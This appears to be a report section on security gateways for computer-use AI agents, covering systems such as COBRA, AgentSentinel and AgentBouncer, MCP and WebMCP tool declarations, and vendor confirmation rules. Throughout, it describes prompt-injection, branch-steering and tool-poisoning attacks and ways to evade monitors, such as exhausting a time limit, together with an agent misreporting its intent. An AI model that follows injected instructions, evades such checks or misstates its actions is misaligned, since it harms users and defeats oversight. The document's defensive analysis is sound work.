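CeLLMate's permissions last for the whole task, which can be longer than the agent needs them. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and then read reviews of the supplier. Unless a counter limits the agent to one payment, the permission to pay is still active while it reads the reviews, and one of them might contain a prompt injection meant to trigger another payment.

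Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, describe COBRA, a system that ties permissions to the steps of a plan. It extends the isolated planner that Foerster and colleagues built earlier, and works like this:

1. As in the earlier system, a planning model writes a program with branches before the agent looks at the screen. It can now also use any sitemaps that the user has approved.
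2. For each branch, the planning model lists the sites and operations that the agent may use, and sets limits on the values it may send.
3. During the task, a vision model reads the screen and returns values in a fixed format, such as a number for a price. Ordinary code uses these values to choose a branch.
4. The branch's permissions take effect when the program enters it and expire when the program leaves. A branch inside another must also respect the outer branch's limits.
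5. A modified version of ceLLMate's proxy checks every HTTP request against the current permissions. Another proxy checks calls to tools that services offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

This limits the damage from branch steering. Suppose the plan allows a purchase if the price is at most $50. An advertisement that displays "$40" could make the vision model misread the price, and the program would enter the branch that buys the item. But if the order request contains the real price of $80, the proxy blocks the request.

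Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, their own set of 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse work and changes to a patient's dose. They used 199 attacks, 74 of which could also work against agents without COBRA's special features. Of these 74, 94.4% succeeded against an ordinary agent using UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and 89.5% succeeded against the earlier isolated planner. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA. On harmless tasks, COBRA succeeded 97% as often as the isolated planner and wrongly blocked an action in 4 of 138 runs.

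COBRA's perfect score on STEER-Bench is partly due to the benchmark's design. Each group of attacks targets one of COBRA's own protections, and an attack counts as successful only if it breaks the permissions in force at the time. If the planning model had granted overly broad permissions, a harmful action might not have counted. The score is therefore better evidence that COBRA enforces its permissions than that it chooses them well.

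COBRA's results on WASP show how much the sitemaps contribute. Without them, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so it blocked the five attacks that contacted a different site, but all 14 that used an unauthorised operation on the same site succeeded. With sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, none of the 19 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed all the harmless tasks. In one attack, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, but an injected instruction told the agent to create a deploy key, which gives access to a project's code. Both requests go to GitLab, so COBRA needs the sitemap to tell them apart.

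Planning without seeing the screen still costs a capable agent many successes. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA with ordinary agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within five attempts:

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5 | 36.8 |
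| Claude Sonnet 5 in every role | 51.0 | 38.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 in every role | 42.1 | 25.5 |

COBRA's advantage with UI-TARS isn't surprising, because GPT-5 wrote its plans while the ordinary agent had only the small model. When both systems used the same model throughout, COBRA completed far fewer tasks.

On the first attempt, COBRA with GPT-5 and UI-TARS completed 21.6% of the tasks. When GPT-5 wrote five plans and merged them into one, this rose to 29.1%, and each task cost $0.59. No approved sitemaps were available for these tasks, so COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact.

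### Effects that don't appear in a request

Both systems work best when every effect requires an HTTP request that shows what the effect will be. Many website actions meet this condition, but there are important exceptions.

Some actions don't use HTTP. An agent that deletes a file in a file manager sends no request, and a desktop email program may send a message through SMTP, an email protocol. Meng and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can't reach local files or change the browser's settings. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 51 prompt injections from OS-Harm, 30 of which used channels such as SMTP that its HTTP proxy doesn't inspect. COBRA still blocked these because the attackers' actions weren't in the plan. But if the user had asked the agent to send an email, sending would have been in the plan, and the proxy could not have checked the recipient.

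Many websites use WebSockets, connections that stay open so the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. An online document editor, for example, may use one to send each small edit. The messages are often in a site-specific format, sometimes binary, so a gateway can't look them up as it would an ordinary request. Meng and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Free text is hard to judge even when the gateway can read it, because a polite comment and an abusive one may go to the same address in the same field. For this reason, Zingrillo and colleagues excluded two of WASP's 21 attacks from their comparison. A gateway could have a language model judge the text, but it would then lose the certainty of a fixed rule.

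When the request doesn't contain the price, as on Amazon, COBRA can't reliably enforce a price limit, because its vision model may confuse the real total with a price in an advertisement or a review. CeLLMate can, because the sitemap identifies the element that contains the total. The server may also do something the request doesn't reveal, as it does for the customer with one-click payment.

### Where the sitemaps will come from

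Websites rarely publish agent sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations. They could see which function handles each request because GitLab's code is public, but an outsider can't do this for most shops.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool called MESA that drafts sitemaps. It visits a site's pages, records the links and forms it finds, and asks a language model to list the operations they offer. In two tests, its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks from OSWorld-MCP (72%) and 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit (69.2%).

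COBRA blocks operations that the approved sitemap doesn't list, so roughly three in ten of these tasks would fail unless someone completed the draft sitemap. With ceLLMate, a gap in the sitemap leaves the user no safer than they would be without it. In both systems, a person has to check the sitemap and update it when the site changes. COBRA also stores a hash of the approved version and asks the user to approve the sitemap again if anything in it changes, including a description.

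The website's owner is in the best position to do this work but may have little reason to. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that some owners depend on advertising to human visitors, and others may not want to expose their sites' operations to agents.

### System calls on the desktop

A desktop program can delete a file or contact another computer only by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. Checking these calls gives a gateway information about actions that don't use HTTP.

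For example, a gateway can use these calls to tell what clicking a bin icon does to a file. On Linux, a program normally calls "rename" to move the file to a recoverable folder and "unlink" to erase it.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSentinel*, describe a monitor that uses 16 probes in Linux to record when the agent's programs start or stop a process, open, rename or delete a file, or use the network. AgentSentinel suspends a program after a sensitive event and applies fixed rules. If the rules don't decide the case, a language model decides whether the program may continue, using a summary of the task and the chain of programs that led to the event. If not, AgentSentinel kills the program.

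In one case, an agent whose task was to view a web page clicked a browser icon. The coordinates didn't show whether the click suited the task, but the monitor recorded the browser starting.

Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios, in which the agent could run terminal commands as well as click. Without a defence, 87% of the attacks succeeded on average across four models. AgentSentinel handled 79.6% of the scenarios correctly on average, and 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four. A version that reviewed the agent's commands but not the system events handled only 29.2%.

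AgentSentinel can misjudge text typed in stages. In one task, the agent took two steps to type a command that changes a folder's owner, and the monitor flagged the first part because it named a different folder from the one in the task. AgentSentinel also limits how long it checks each program, to avoid causing timeouts. Once it reaches the limit (110 seconds in the tests), it stops enforcing its rules on that program, so an attacker could try to use up the time with harmless operations.

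A later test found that AgentSentinel can act too late, which is a more serious problem. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) ran 340 attacks on a coding agent. AgentSentinel reduced the share that succeeded from 99.41% to 33.82%, but in 24 of the attacks it killed the program only after the program had done all the intended harm. Deleting a file can take a single system call, and killing the program afterwards doesn't bring the file back.

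Joos and Pradel's own system, AgentBouncer, makes Linux hold each relevant call until the gateway decides whether to allow it. This reduced the success rate of the attacks to 10.59%. A typical task without an attack required about 28,000 decisions. The gateway made nearly all of them using a fixed list and a record of earlier decisions, and a language model had to judge only about eight. The checks added an average of 47 seconds to tasks that took about a minute without them.

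A blocked system call returns a permission error, and the program can often carry on. AgentBouncer wrongly blocked at least one call during 3.42% of the agent's harmless commands, but only 0.25% of the harmless commands failed as a result. Joos and Pradel didn't test an agent that uses a mouse. A desktop program might also keep running if one call is blocked after a click, but the false alarm rate could be quite different.

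A system call doesn't necessarily show what a program is writing or sending. AgentBouncer's language model receives a file's name but not the new text, and 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a startup file succeeded. For a network connection, the call contains only a numerical address and a port, and encryption usually hides the rest. AgentSentinel classified the connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer did so in only 2, because it sends all traffic through a proxy that can decrypt HTTP requests.

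The table shows what each kind of gateway can learn on its own:

| Action | From HTTP requests | From system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering shoes in a browser | The address and fields of the request | At most, a connection to the shop |
| Erasing a local file | Nothing | The deletion and the file's location |
| Sending email through SMTP | Nothing | A connection to the mail server |
| Editing a shared document over a WebSocket | Perhaps an unreadable message | At most, a connection to the site |

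If the browser is already connected to the shop, clicking "Continue" may not open a new connection. A gateway for a whole desktop therefore needs to check both requests and system calls. On Android phones, *OS-Sentinel* (2025) uses file changes, network activity and new permissions to find effects that the screen doesn't show.

### Trial runs in a copy of the computer

A gateway can also copy the computer's current state, perform the action in the copy and examine the result. If the result is acceptable, the user keeps the copy. Otherwise, the gateway deletes it, and the original is unchanged.

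Trial runs can reveal problems that are hard to predict from a single system call. For example, the gateway could change the main version of Python in the copy and then check whether the other programs still start.

The main practical difficulty is speed. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes disk-based snapshots of virtual machines as impractical when an agent needs copies in less than a second. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system, which briefly freezes the workspace, records which programs are running and recreates them in a separate container. The two versions share memory until one changes something, so the system doesn't have to copy everything at the start.

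TClone made copies up to 4.9 times as fast as a standard virtual machine system. Complete tasks took 1.9 times as long with the virtual machines as with TClone. TClone can also turn the copy into the user's real workspace, so the gateway doesn't have to repeat an approved action in the original, where the result might differ.

The gateway still has to recognise a bad result. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. They ran each of an agent's proposed actions in a virtual machine and showed the resulting screenshots to a model, which chose the best action. When the agent also had a tutorial for the task, the screenshots made almost no difference. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the agent completed 57.4% of the tasks without them and between 57.5% and 58.0% with them.

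The main problem was that the model often failed to recognise progress or a completed task, even when it had an accurate picture of what would happen. The study measured task success, not safety, and a deleted folder may be easier to recognise than progress towards a goal. But a gateway that shows a similar model the result of a trial could also miss some harmful changes.

Trial runs in a copy of the user's computer don't work for a remote payment, because the shop's server isn't copied. The browser in the copy is still logged in to the user's real account, so if the user has one-click payment and the agent clicks "Continue", the shop receives a real order. Deleting the copy doesn't cancel it, and trying three ways to complete a purchase could result in three orders. Huang and colleagues warn that trial copies may send messages, submit forms or call APIs, and that these external effects need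 separate controls.

*Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that cover remote as well as local state. But these snapshots can undo a remote effect only if the remote service can restore its earlier state, and an ordinary customer can't restore a shop's database or make a bank erase its record of a payment. A shop could offer a test version of its checkout for agents to practise on, but the agent would have to be sure it wasn't using the real one.

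The gateway can make a trial safer by holding back any request that might change something on a server. It can still check local effects, such as changes to files and settings. But a trial of "Continue" would stop at a POST request to /checkout/continue, and the gateway would have to send that request to find out whether it places an order.

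## Can applications and agents state what an action means?

The shop's developers know what "Continue" does for each customer. They could declare "place an order" as an action that the agent calls to run the application's code, which would leave the gateway much less to work out. The agent can also state its intent, but that statement comes from the model and doesn't affect what the click does.

### Four systems for declaring operations

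Many services already offer operations, called tools, to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the *Tools* part of the MCP specification (2026), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. For example, a shopping tool called add_item takes a basket ID and a product code.

An MCP tool has no field for whether the user must approve a call. The specification leaves that decision mostly to the application that runs the agent. It advises the application to show the user the arguments and ask before sensitive operations. The server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, which a shop could use to ask for the user's approval.

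The fifth version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers' software for MCP now gets over 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

WebMCP does something similar for web pages. A page registers a tool with a name, a description, a schema and a JavaScript function that carries out the operation. A developer can also turn an existing form into a tool by annotating its HTML. Google (2026) gives "checkout" and "filter_results" as examples of tools. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, lets a tool's function pause to show the user a confirmation dialog. But as of April 2026, the draft's instructions to browsers for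 this feature read "TODO: fill this out."

WebMCP is still experimental. Since version 149, Chrome has been running an origin trial, a public test that websites can sign up for. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) schedules the trial to end with version 156 and the feature to be released in version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* trial was listed as ending on 17 November 2026. The WebMCP draft isn't on the formal track to become a web standard.

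Apple introduced App Intents in 2022 with iOS 16. Siri and the Shortcuts app use it to run operations inside other apps. To define an operation, a developer writes a short piece of code with a title, typed parameters and a function called "perform". A shoe shop's app could declare an "Order shoes" intent with parameters for the model, size and delivery address. If "perform" calls requestConfirmation, the user has to approve before the rest of the code runs.

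AppFunctions is the Android equivalent. The main example in Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* is createTask(title, dueDateTime, location), which adds a reminder to a to-do app. Only the title is required. An agent needs a special Android permission to find and call these functions. Google's examples have no field for confirmation, although a developer could mention the need for it in the description.

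On 4 November 2026, Google published a release candidate of the AppFunctions library, normally the last step before a finished version. But as of May, only trusted testers could use AppFunctions with Gemini.

When a confirmation step is inside a function's code, as in App Intents and WebMCP, a gateway can't tell from the function's declaration whether the user will be asked to confirm. The gateway may let a purchase through without any confirmation, or ask the user to confirm something that the app then asks about again.

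### "Continue" as place_order(total, address)

Suppose the invented shop declares two operations. The first, review_order(), calculates the total with delivery. The second, place_order(total, address), creates the order and charges the customer. One-click payment changes what the button does but not what these functions do, so an agent that needs only the price can call review_order() for any of the twenty customers without the gateway having to question them.

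The gateway can also enforce rules that it could barely express for a click:

| The user's rule | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|
| Do not buy anything | Blocks every call to place_order |
| Spend no more than $50 | Allows the call only if the total is at most 5000 cents |
| Deliver only to my home | Compares the address with the one the user has saved |
| Place only one order | Counts the calls |

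The total is in cents because the Model Context Protocol specification doesn't allow decimals in arguments that are copied into the headers of the HTTP request. A tool's developer can choose which arguments to copy there, where a proxy can read them without parsing the rest of the message. They can be text, whole numbers or true-or-false values, so $49.99 has to become 4999. The specification also warns developers not to copy personal data into headers, so a gateway would have to read the body of the request to check the address.

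The rules a gateway can enforce depend on which arguments the shop's developers choose. MCP doesn't keep a session between calls, so a shop typically gives the agent a basket ID to include each time. If the shop declared place_order(basket_id), the call would name the operation but not include the price or address. The gateway could still enforce "do not buy anything", but to enforce a spending limit it would have to find the total elsewhere, as ceLLMate does on Amazon.

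Even with the total in the call, the limit works only if the shop treats that number as binding, because the agent fills it in and may have misread the page. If the call contains 4900 but the basket costs $80, the shop should refuse the order instead of charging $80. The order will then also fail if the price rises on the server after the gateway's check, a change that no comparison of two screenshots can catch.

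The name an application declares for a tool can be as vague as a button's label. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides, describes a hypothetical shop with a tool called "finalizeCart". If a user only wants to see the final cart, the agent might place an order instead, because the name could mean either "review cart contents" or "complete purchase". The slides raise the question of whether the agent would be to blame for misreading the name, or the shop for not testing it with different agents and in different languages. A gateway that blocks tool names containing "order", "buy" or "pay" would let finalizeCart through.

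### How many steps a named operation saves

Foerster and colleagues compared the plans that their isolated planner wrote for a desktop with plans for AgentDojo, a simulated benchmark in which agents use typed tools such as send_email. These are the averages per plan:

| | Typed tools | Desktop, first version | Desktop, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
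| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

The desktop plans need separate branches for a cookie notice, a browser that is already open and a click that misses, none of which a planner has to handle if it can call send_email.

The final desktop plans have about eight times as many calls as the plans with typed tools, but this exaggerates how many calls an application would save by declaring its operations. The two benchmarks contain different tasks. Roughly half of a desktop plan is fallbacks that don't run, and many of the calls only look at the screen, so a gateway wouldn't have to approve them. The first version of the desktop planner prepared for fewer problems, and its plans had about four times as many calls as those with typed tools.

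Still, any reduction in the number of actions helps a gateway. It has fewer actions to interpret, and there are fewer moments between a check and a click when the page can change. A person approving the plan can also read five calls more carefully than forty.

Some evidence suggests that tools also help agents finish tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA, which can use MCP tools, with the earlier isolated planner on 86 tasks that both teams had tested. COBRA completed 36 and the earlier system completed 22. The systems differ in other ways too, so the tools may account for only part of the gain.

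### What the agent's own description is good for

Gemini's computer-use actions all have an intent field, even those that only wait or take a screenshot. On the shop page, the model might propose a click at (620, 710) on its grid with the intent "Open the review page to see the total".

Stated intents are useful in a log. If an agent orders the wrong shoes on its ninetieth action, an investigator would learn little from a list of coordinates. If the log also recorded the intent of each action, the investigator could look for the step where the agent began pursuing something the user hadn't asked for.

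The agent's stated intent can also make a question to the user easier to understand. "Open the review page to see the total?" is easy to answer, while "Allow a click at (892, 639)?" is almost impossible. But if a customer with one-click payment agrees to open the review page, the click will buy the shoes. The gateway should therefore also show the details it has checked independently, such as the button's name and the form's address, and make clear that the description came from the agent.

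The gateway can also compare the intent with the result of a hit test. Here are four possible clicks on the shop page:

| Stated intent | Control at the point | What happens | Does the comparison reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the shoes for later | "Continue" button | The click misses its target | Yes |
| Close the cookie notice | Image linking to another site | The agent falls for an advertisement | Probably |
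| Open the review page | "Place order" button | The agent misreports its action | Yes |
| Open the review page | "Continue" button | The customer with one-click payment buys the shoes | No |

In the last row, the agent's description matches the label but is wrong for this customer. The comparison also misses a prompt injection if the deceived agent accurately writes "Send the file" before it clicks "Send".

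The same model produces both the intent and the click from the same screenshot, so the intent isn't independent evidence about the click. If the model has misunderstood the page, both will probably reflect that. An attacker who can influence the click may also be able to influence the intent, as Foerster and colleagues did with their altered advertisement. If the gateway passes the intent to another model for a decision, it could also pass along an attacker's text.

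An accurate intent can still be incomplete, because the application carrying out the action may do more than was requested. To type text, Google's sample code first selects everything in the field, using the Mac shortcut, and deletes it. An agent that intends to "add a closing line" to a letter could erase the letter. If an action has no intent, the same code logs "N/A" and performs the action anyway.

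A gateway can reasonably use an agent's stated intent to be stricter, but not to be more lenient. If the agent writes "Place the order", the gateway has a good reason to stop, whatever the button's label is. If the agent writes "Open the review page", the gateway should run the same checks it would run without that description.

### Who vouches for a declaration?

Someone also has to vouch for an application's declaration, because a tool's description, like a button's accessible name, may not match the code that runs.

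MCP lets developers describe a tool's effects with four hints. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post about these hints, explains them as follows:

| Hint | What it means if true | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
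| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

The defaults are the most cautious values, so a gateway should treat a tool without hints as one that could delete things. But many servers provide no hints, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The hints also correspond poorly to the actions that matter to a user. The post advises developers to set destructiveHint to false for operations that only add something. An order adds a record to the shop's database and deletes nothing, so the shop could truthfully describe place_order as non-destructive. The same label would be truthful for a tool that sends email. A gateway that asks the user only about destructive tools would allow both actions without asking. It should ask about every tool that isn't read-only, or keep its own list of operations that spend money or contact other people.

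WebMCP's draft has even fewer hints, with one for read-only tools but none for destructive ones. At a meeting recorded by W3C (2025), the group still had open issues on how to describe side effects and on special permissions for destructive actions. Google has since recommended another hint that marks a tool's output as untrusted content.

A hint may also be false. The MCP specification requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a hint it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call them hints and let each application decide how much to rely on them.

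A company that runs its own MCP servers can reasonably base rules on their hints, because it can inspect the code and hold its own staff responsible. It has no such assurance about a server an employee found on the internet. But according to the post, most applications trust any server the user has installed. One of Google's demonstration extensions for WebMCP goes further and always trusts the page's hints.

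For agents in general use, Google (2026) recommends assuming that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. This protects against developers who forget to label their tools, but a dishonest developer can still mark a tool that makes changes as read-only. As with the agent's intent, the gateway could use a hint from an unknown site only as a reason for more caution.

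Even an accurate hint describes only one tool, while the danger may come from a combination of tools. A tool that searches the user's email may be harmless by itself, but it becomes a risk if the agent has also read a malicious calendar invitation and can send messages to strangers. Instructions in the invitation could then lead the agent to find private emails and send them out. A gateway can deal with this by keeping a record of the session and, once a tool has returned outside content, requiring approval for anything that sends data elsewhere.

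### When the same call has two different effects

A dishonest server can attack through the declaration. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions for the agent, which the agent may read before it visits any website. A server can also register a tool under the name of one the user has approved, or change a tool after approval.

COBRA defends against the last two by hashing approved tool definitions, as it does with sitemaps, and checking that each call goes to the approved server. Zingrillo and colleagues tested it on MCPSecBench, a set of 17 attacks. It blocked all nine that were of the kinds COBRA is meant to stop. The other eight exploited things like bugs in the software that runs the agent.

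The COBRA evaluation also used MCPTox, a collection of 1,223 tool-poisoning cases. In 1,210 of these, the attack made the agent call a different tool or use different arguments. All 1,210 attacks succeeded without enforcement, but COBRA blocked every one because the calls broke the limits in the plan. Under attack, the agent completed its legitimate task in 79% of cases with COBRA, compared with 100% without enforcement. This drop was mostly because the planner sometimes failed to write a suitable plan.

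In the other 13 cases, the legitimate and malicious calls used the same tool and the same arguments, and differed only in their hidden effect on the server. Similarly, after receiving place_order(4900, "home"), the invented shop could send the shoes and also sell the customer's address. Neither COBRA nor any other gateway that sees only the call can tell the legitimate call from the malicious one.

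The 13 cases make up about 1% of the collection, but hidden effects aren't necessarily rare in real attacks. The collection focuses on attacks that trick the agent into doing something else, and a server's owner who wants to misuse the data in an ordinary call doesn't need to trick the agent.

A website's own tools are somewhat easier to check because a WebMCP tool runs in the page, so any request it sends to the shop must go through the browser. If a tool called "view_details" sends a request that the shop's agent sitemap lists as PlaceOrder, a gateway that checks HTTP requests can catch the mismatch. The gateway still can't see what happens on the shop's server afterwards.

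Clicking has the same limitation. A customer who clicks "Place order" also has to trust the shop to send the shoes and charge the right amount. A declaration makes clear which operation the agent is requesting, but the user needs other reasons to trust the company that performs it.

### Why clicks will remain

Google tells website owners that agents will complete more purchases and bookings if they don't have to guess what each button does. WebMCP tools also run on the visible page, so the customer still sees the shop's design and brand. A small site with ordinary forms may need only a few extra HTML attributes.

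Complex sites take more work, and Google warns that developers may have to restructure their code to keep the tools consistent with the visible page. Some site owners also have commercial reasons not to offer tools, the same ones that apply to agent sitemaps.

A callable operation can also expose problems that people used to work around. InfoQ (2026) describes a refund tool that follows an outdated policy. An employee might notice that the policy had changed, but an agent could issue the wrong refund without triggering an error. Similarly, a user who can open a page may not be entitled to do everything the system behind it allows. An agent might use that extra access where a person might know not to.

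Adoption will therefore probably be uneven. Shops that want more orders have a clear reason to declare a checkout, but the owner of an old admin panel has much less reason to add anything, so agents will probably still have to click there. Even on a modern site, part of a page may remain undeclared. By default, WebMCP doesn't let an embedded frame from another site register tools, so a payment company's card form can't offer one unless the shop allows it. An agent also can't find out which tools a site has until it visits the site.

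Google is preparing for this on Android. Besides AppFunctions, the Android Developers Blog (2026) describes a system that lets an agent operate apps through their normal interface without any work from the apps' developers.

Agents don't always use the tools they have. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests on OSWorld-MCP, the agent called an MCP tool in only 336 of 722 evaluations (46.5%).

Even after an application declares an operation, an agent can still click the button that performs it. If the gateway blocks place_order but allows clicks on "Continue", the agent can still buy the shoes for the customer who has one-click payment. The gateway needs to apply the same rule to both routes. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this with 72 attacks that moved a forbidden operation from a tool call to a web request or the other way round. COBRA blocked all 72 when the two routes shared one set of limits,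 but all 72 succeeded when the researchers turned the sharing off.

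## Which actions do vendors hand to a person, and how is the hand-over made?

Suppose a gateway has determined that a click on "Continue" may place an order. It can block the click, ask the user to confirm it, or request a takeover, in which the user clicks the button themselves. Vendors publish rules for this choice, some for developers building agents and some for users of the vendors' own products. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all want a person involved in payments, but they disagree about what the person should do.

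### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI tells developers to sort risky actions into three levels:

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| Takeover | The final step of changing a password; bypassing a safety barrier, such as a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Confirmation just before the action | Deleting data; sending or posting something; paying; changing permissions or sharing settings; solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors); installing new software; changing system settings; medical care; subscribing to or unsubscribing from notifications |
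| Prior approval | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting a browser's permission prompts; passing an age check |

Prior approval means that the user's original request explicitly allows the action. Someone who writes "Log in to my energy supplier and upload this photo of the meter" has approved both the login and the upload. If it is unclear whether the request allows an action, the agent asks right before taking it. Prior approval is not enough for payments, so the agent asks before placing an order even if the user wrote "Buy these shoes."

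The approval has to come from the user's own words. A web page, an email or a document that the user pasted into the request can't grant permission, even if it contains a statement of approval. OpenAI's guide already had the same three levels in June 2026, in an edition written around GPT-5.4.

### Google's seven policies

Google builds seven safety policies into its interface for developers:

| Policy | What it covers | Stated response |
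|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, shop checkouts and regulated goods | Block or confirmation |
| Sensitive data modification | Health, financial and government records | Protection from unauthorised changes |
| Communication tool | Emails, chat messages and drafts | No sending without the user |
| Account creation | New accounts on websites | No registration without the user |
| Data modification | Changes to files, data sharing and deletion | "Regulates" these actions |
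| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts | Takeover |
| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and binding contracts | No acceptance without the user |

Only the policies on payments and cookie banners make clear whether the agent should stop, ask or hand over.

Developers can disable some of the policies. In Google's example, a developer turns off the data modification policy so that an agent can archive old log files. This also removes the check on deletion and data sharing, which the same policy covers. A gateway would need its own rule to restore that check.

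Google also provides a sample instruction that developers can adapt for their agents. Under it, the agent needs the user's permission for a list of actions and carries on with everything else. The list includes saving files from the web but not deleting ordinary files. An agent that followed the instruction literally would ask before downloading a photo but not before deleting every photo in a folder.

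The sample's instructions on CAPTCHAs contradict each other. The first is "You MUST NEVER attempt to solve or bypass the following", but the next is to ask the user to confirm before doing so. If the user agrees, it isn't clear whether the agent or the user should solve the test. The passage on legal terms and cookie banners has the same problem. A gateway needs a definite rule, because after the user answers, it has to either allow or block the agent's next click.

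### Chrome and Claude

Google also makes its own agent, auto browse, which works inside Chrome. It launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists finalising payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts as steps the user may have to take over. The agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits web forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.

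The phrases "may ask" and "aims to ask" don't guarantee that the agent will ask. Google lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes, and holds the user responsible for such purchases. In an announcement for business customers, Google says auto browse pauses either for confirmation or for the user to complete a task such as buying something or sending an email, but doesn't specify which.

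Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the browser agent. In Manual mode, Claude generally asks before each action. In Auto mode, Claude keeps working while an automatic check reviews each action. In Skip mode, Claude doesn't ask, and no automatic check reviews its actions. Auto is the default in the newer side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*.

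Some rules are supposed to apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. It may not make purchases, create accounts, permanently delete anything or carry out instructions it finds in emails and web pages.

These rules are hard to reconcile with Skip mode, in which Claude is not supposed to pause to ask. Skip may turn off the outside check while the model's training still leads it to ask or refuse. In that case, "doesn't pause to ask" is wrong for some actions. If Claude never asks in Skip mode, a user who relies on the rules in every mode could wrongly expect to be asked.

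### The rules compared

"Not listed" in this table means that the vendor's rules don't name the action, although a broader rule may cover it.

| Action | OpenAI's developer guide | Google's developer guide | Chrome auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Confirmation | Confirmation or block | Takeover | Prohibited |
| Message | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation | Depends on the mode |
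| Deletion | Confirmation | Covered, but response unclear | Confirmation | Prohibited if permanent |
| Login | Prior approval | Confirmation | Permission to use a saved password | Not listed |
| CAPTCHA | Confirmation | Unclear | Not listed | Prohibited |
| Cookie banner | Not listed | Takeover | Not listed | Not listed |
| Legal terms | Not listed | Unclear | Takeover | Not listed |
| Password change | Takeover for the final step | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

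The broader rules fill some of the gaps. OpenAI requires confirmation for anything that represents the user to a third party, which probably includes accepting a contract. Claude's rule on sensitive information probably covers typing a password.

Vendors disagree most about payments. On the invented shop page, an agent that followed OpenAI's guide would ask the user and then click "Place order" itself. Chrome would normally leave the click to the user, and Claude in Chrome wouldn't be allowed to click the button at all. Chrome's rule and Claude's have nearly the same result for the user, since both leave the purchase to a person, but a gateway has to handle them differently because it must let the agent continue after a takeover in Chrome.

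A vendor's rules can also differ between its own products. Anthropic has advised developers to have a person confirm before an agent makes payments, accepts cookies or agrees to terms of service, but its own browser agent, Claude in Chrome, isn't allowed to make payments. Claude in Chrome also isn't allowed to permanently delete emails or files. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, Claude can delete things in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, if the user approves. The browser guide counts "deleting emails" as permanent deletion. Many email programs first move a deleted message to a folder from which the user can recover it, so it's unclear whether the ban covers pressing "Delete" or only emptying that folder.

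Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, a guide to an older preview model, relies on warnings about the screen and the website rather than a list of actions.

### What the rules have in common

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how the company drew up the rules for Operator, its earlier browser agent. OpenAI rated tasks and actions by how badly they could harm the user or other people and how easily someone could reverse the result. One of the card's examples is buying the wrong shoes.

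OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 harmful mistakes. The user could have reversed eight of these within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two cases in which the agent removed labels from many emails at once, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

The reminder shows why reversibility is hard to judge in advance. Correcting the date takes seconds, but that only helps if someone notices the error before the patient misses a dose. Losing the email labels doesn't clearly fall under any action in OpenAI's current list, because the emails still exist. Chrome's broader category of modifying the user's data would cover it.

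Five considerations explain most of the rules:

- **Reversibility** explains why deleting a file needs a confirmation but moving one may not.
- **Effects on other people** explain the rules on sharing settings.
- **Speaking for the user** explains the rules on emails and posts.
- **Secrets** explain why OpenAI wants the user to finish changing a password, and why it counts typing private data into a form as sending it.
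- **Legal consent** explains the rules on contracts and cookie banners.

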